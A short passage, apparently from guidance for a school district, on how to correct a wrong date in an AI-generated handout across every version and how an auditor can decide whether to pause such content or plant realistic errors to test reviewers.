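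The correction has to reach every version. The Spanish edition, the answer sheet and the automatic quiz may all repeat the wrong date, and fixing only the English handout would leave pupils with two different dates. Someone other than the person who wrote the correction should check it against the source.

If the auditor finds no similar errors in other handouts from the same AI system and reviewer, correcting this one may be enough. If five of the next 20 handouts have similar errors, the district should stop releasing that kind of content until it knows why. The auditor can also change the details of each error that got past review and plant it in the next test as a realistic example.
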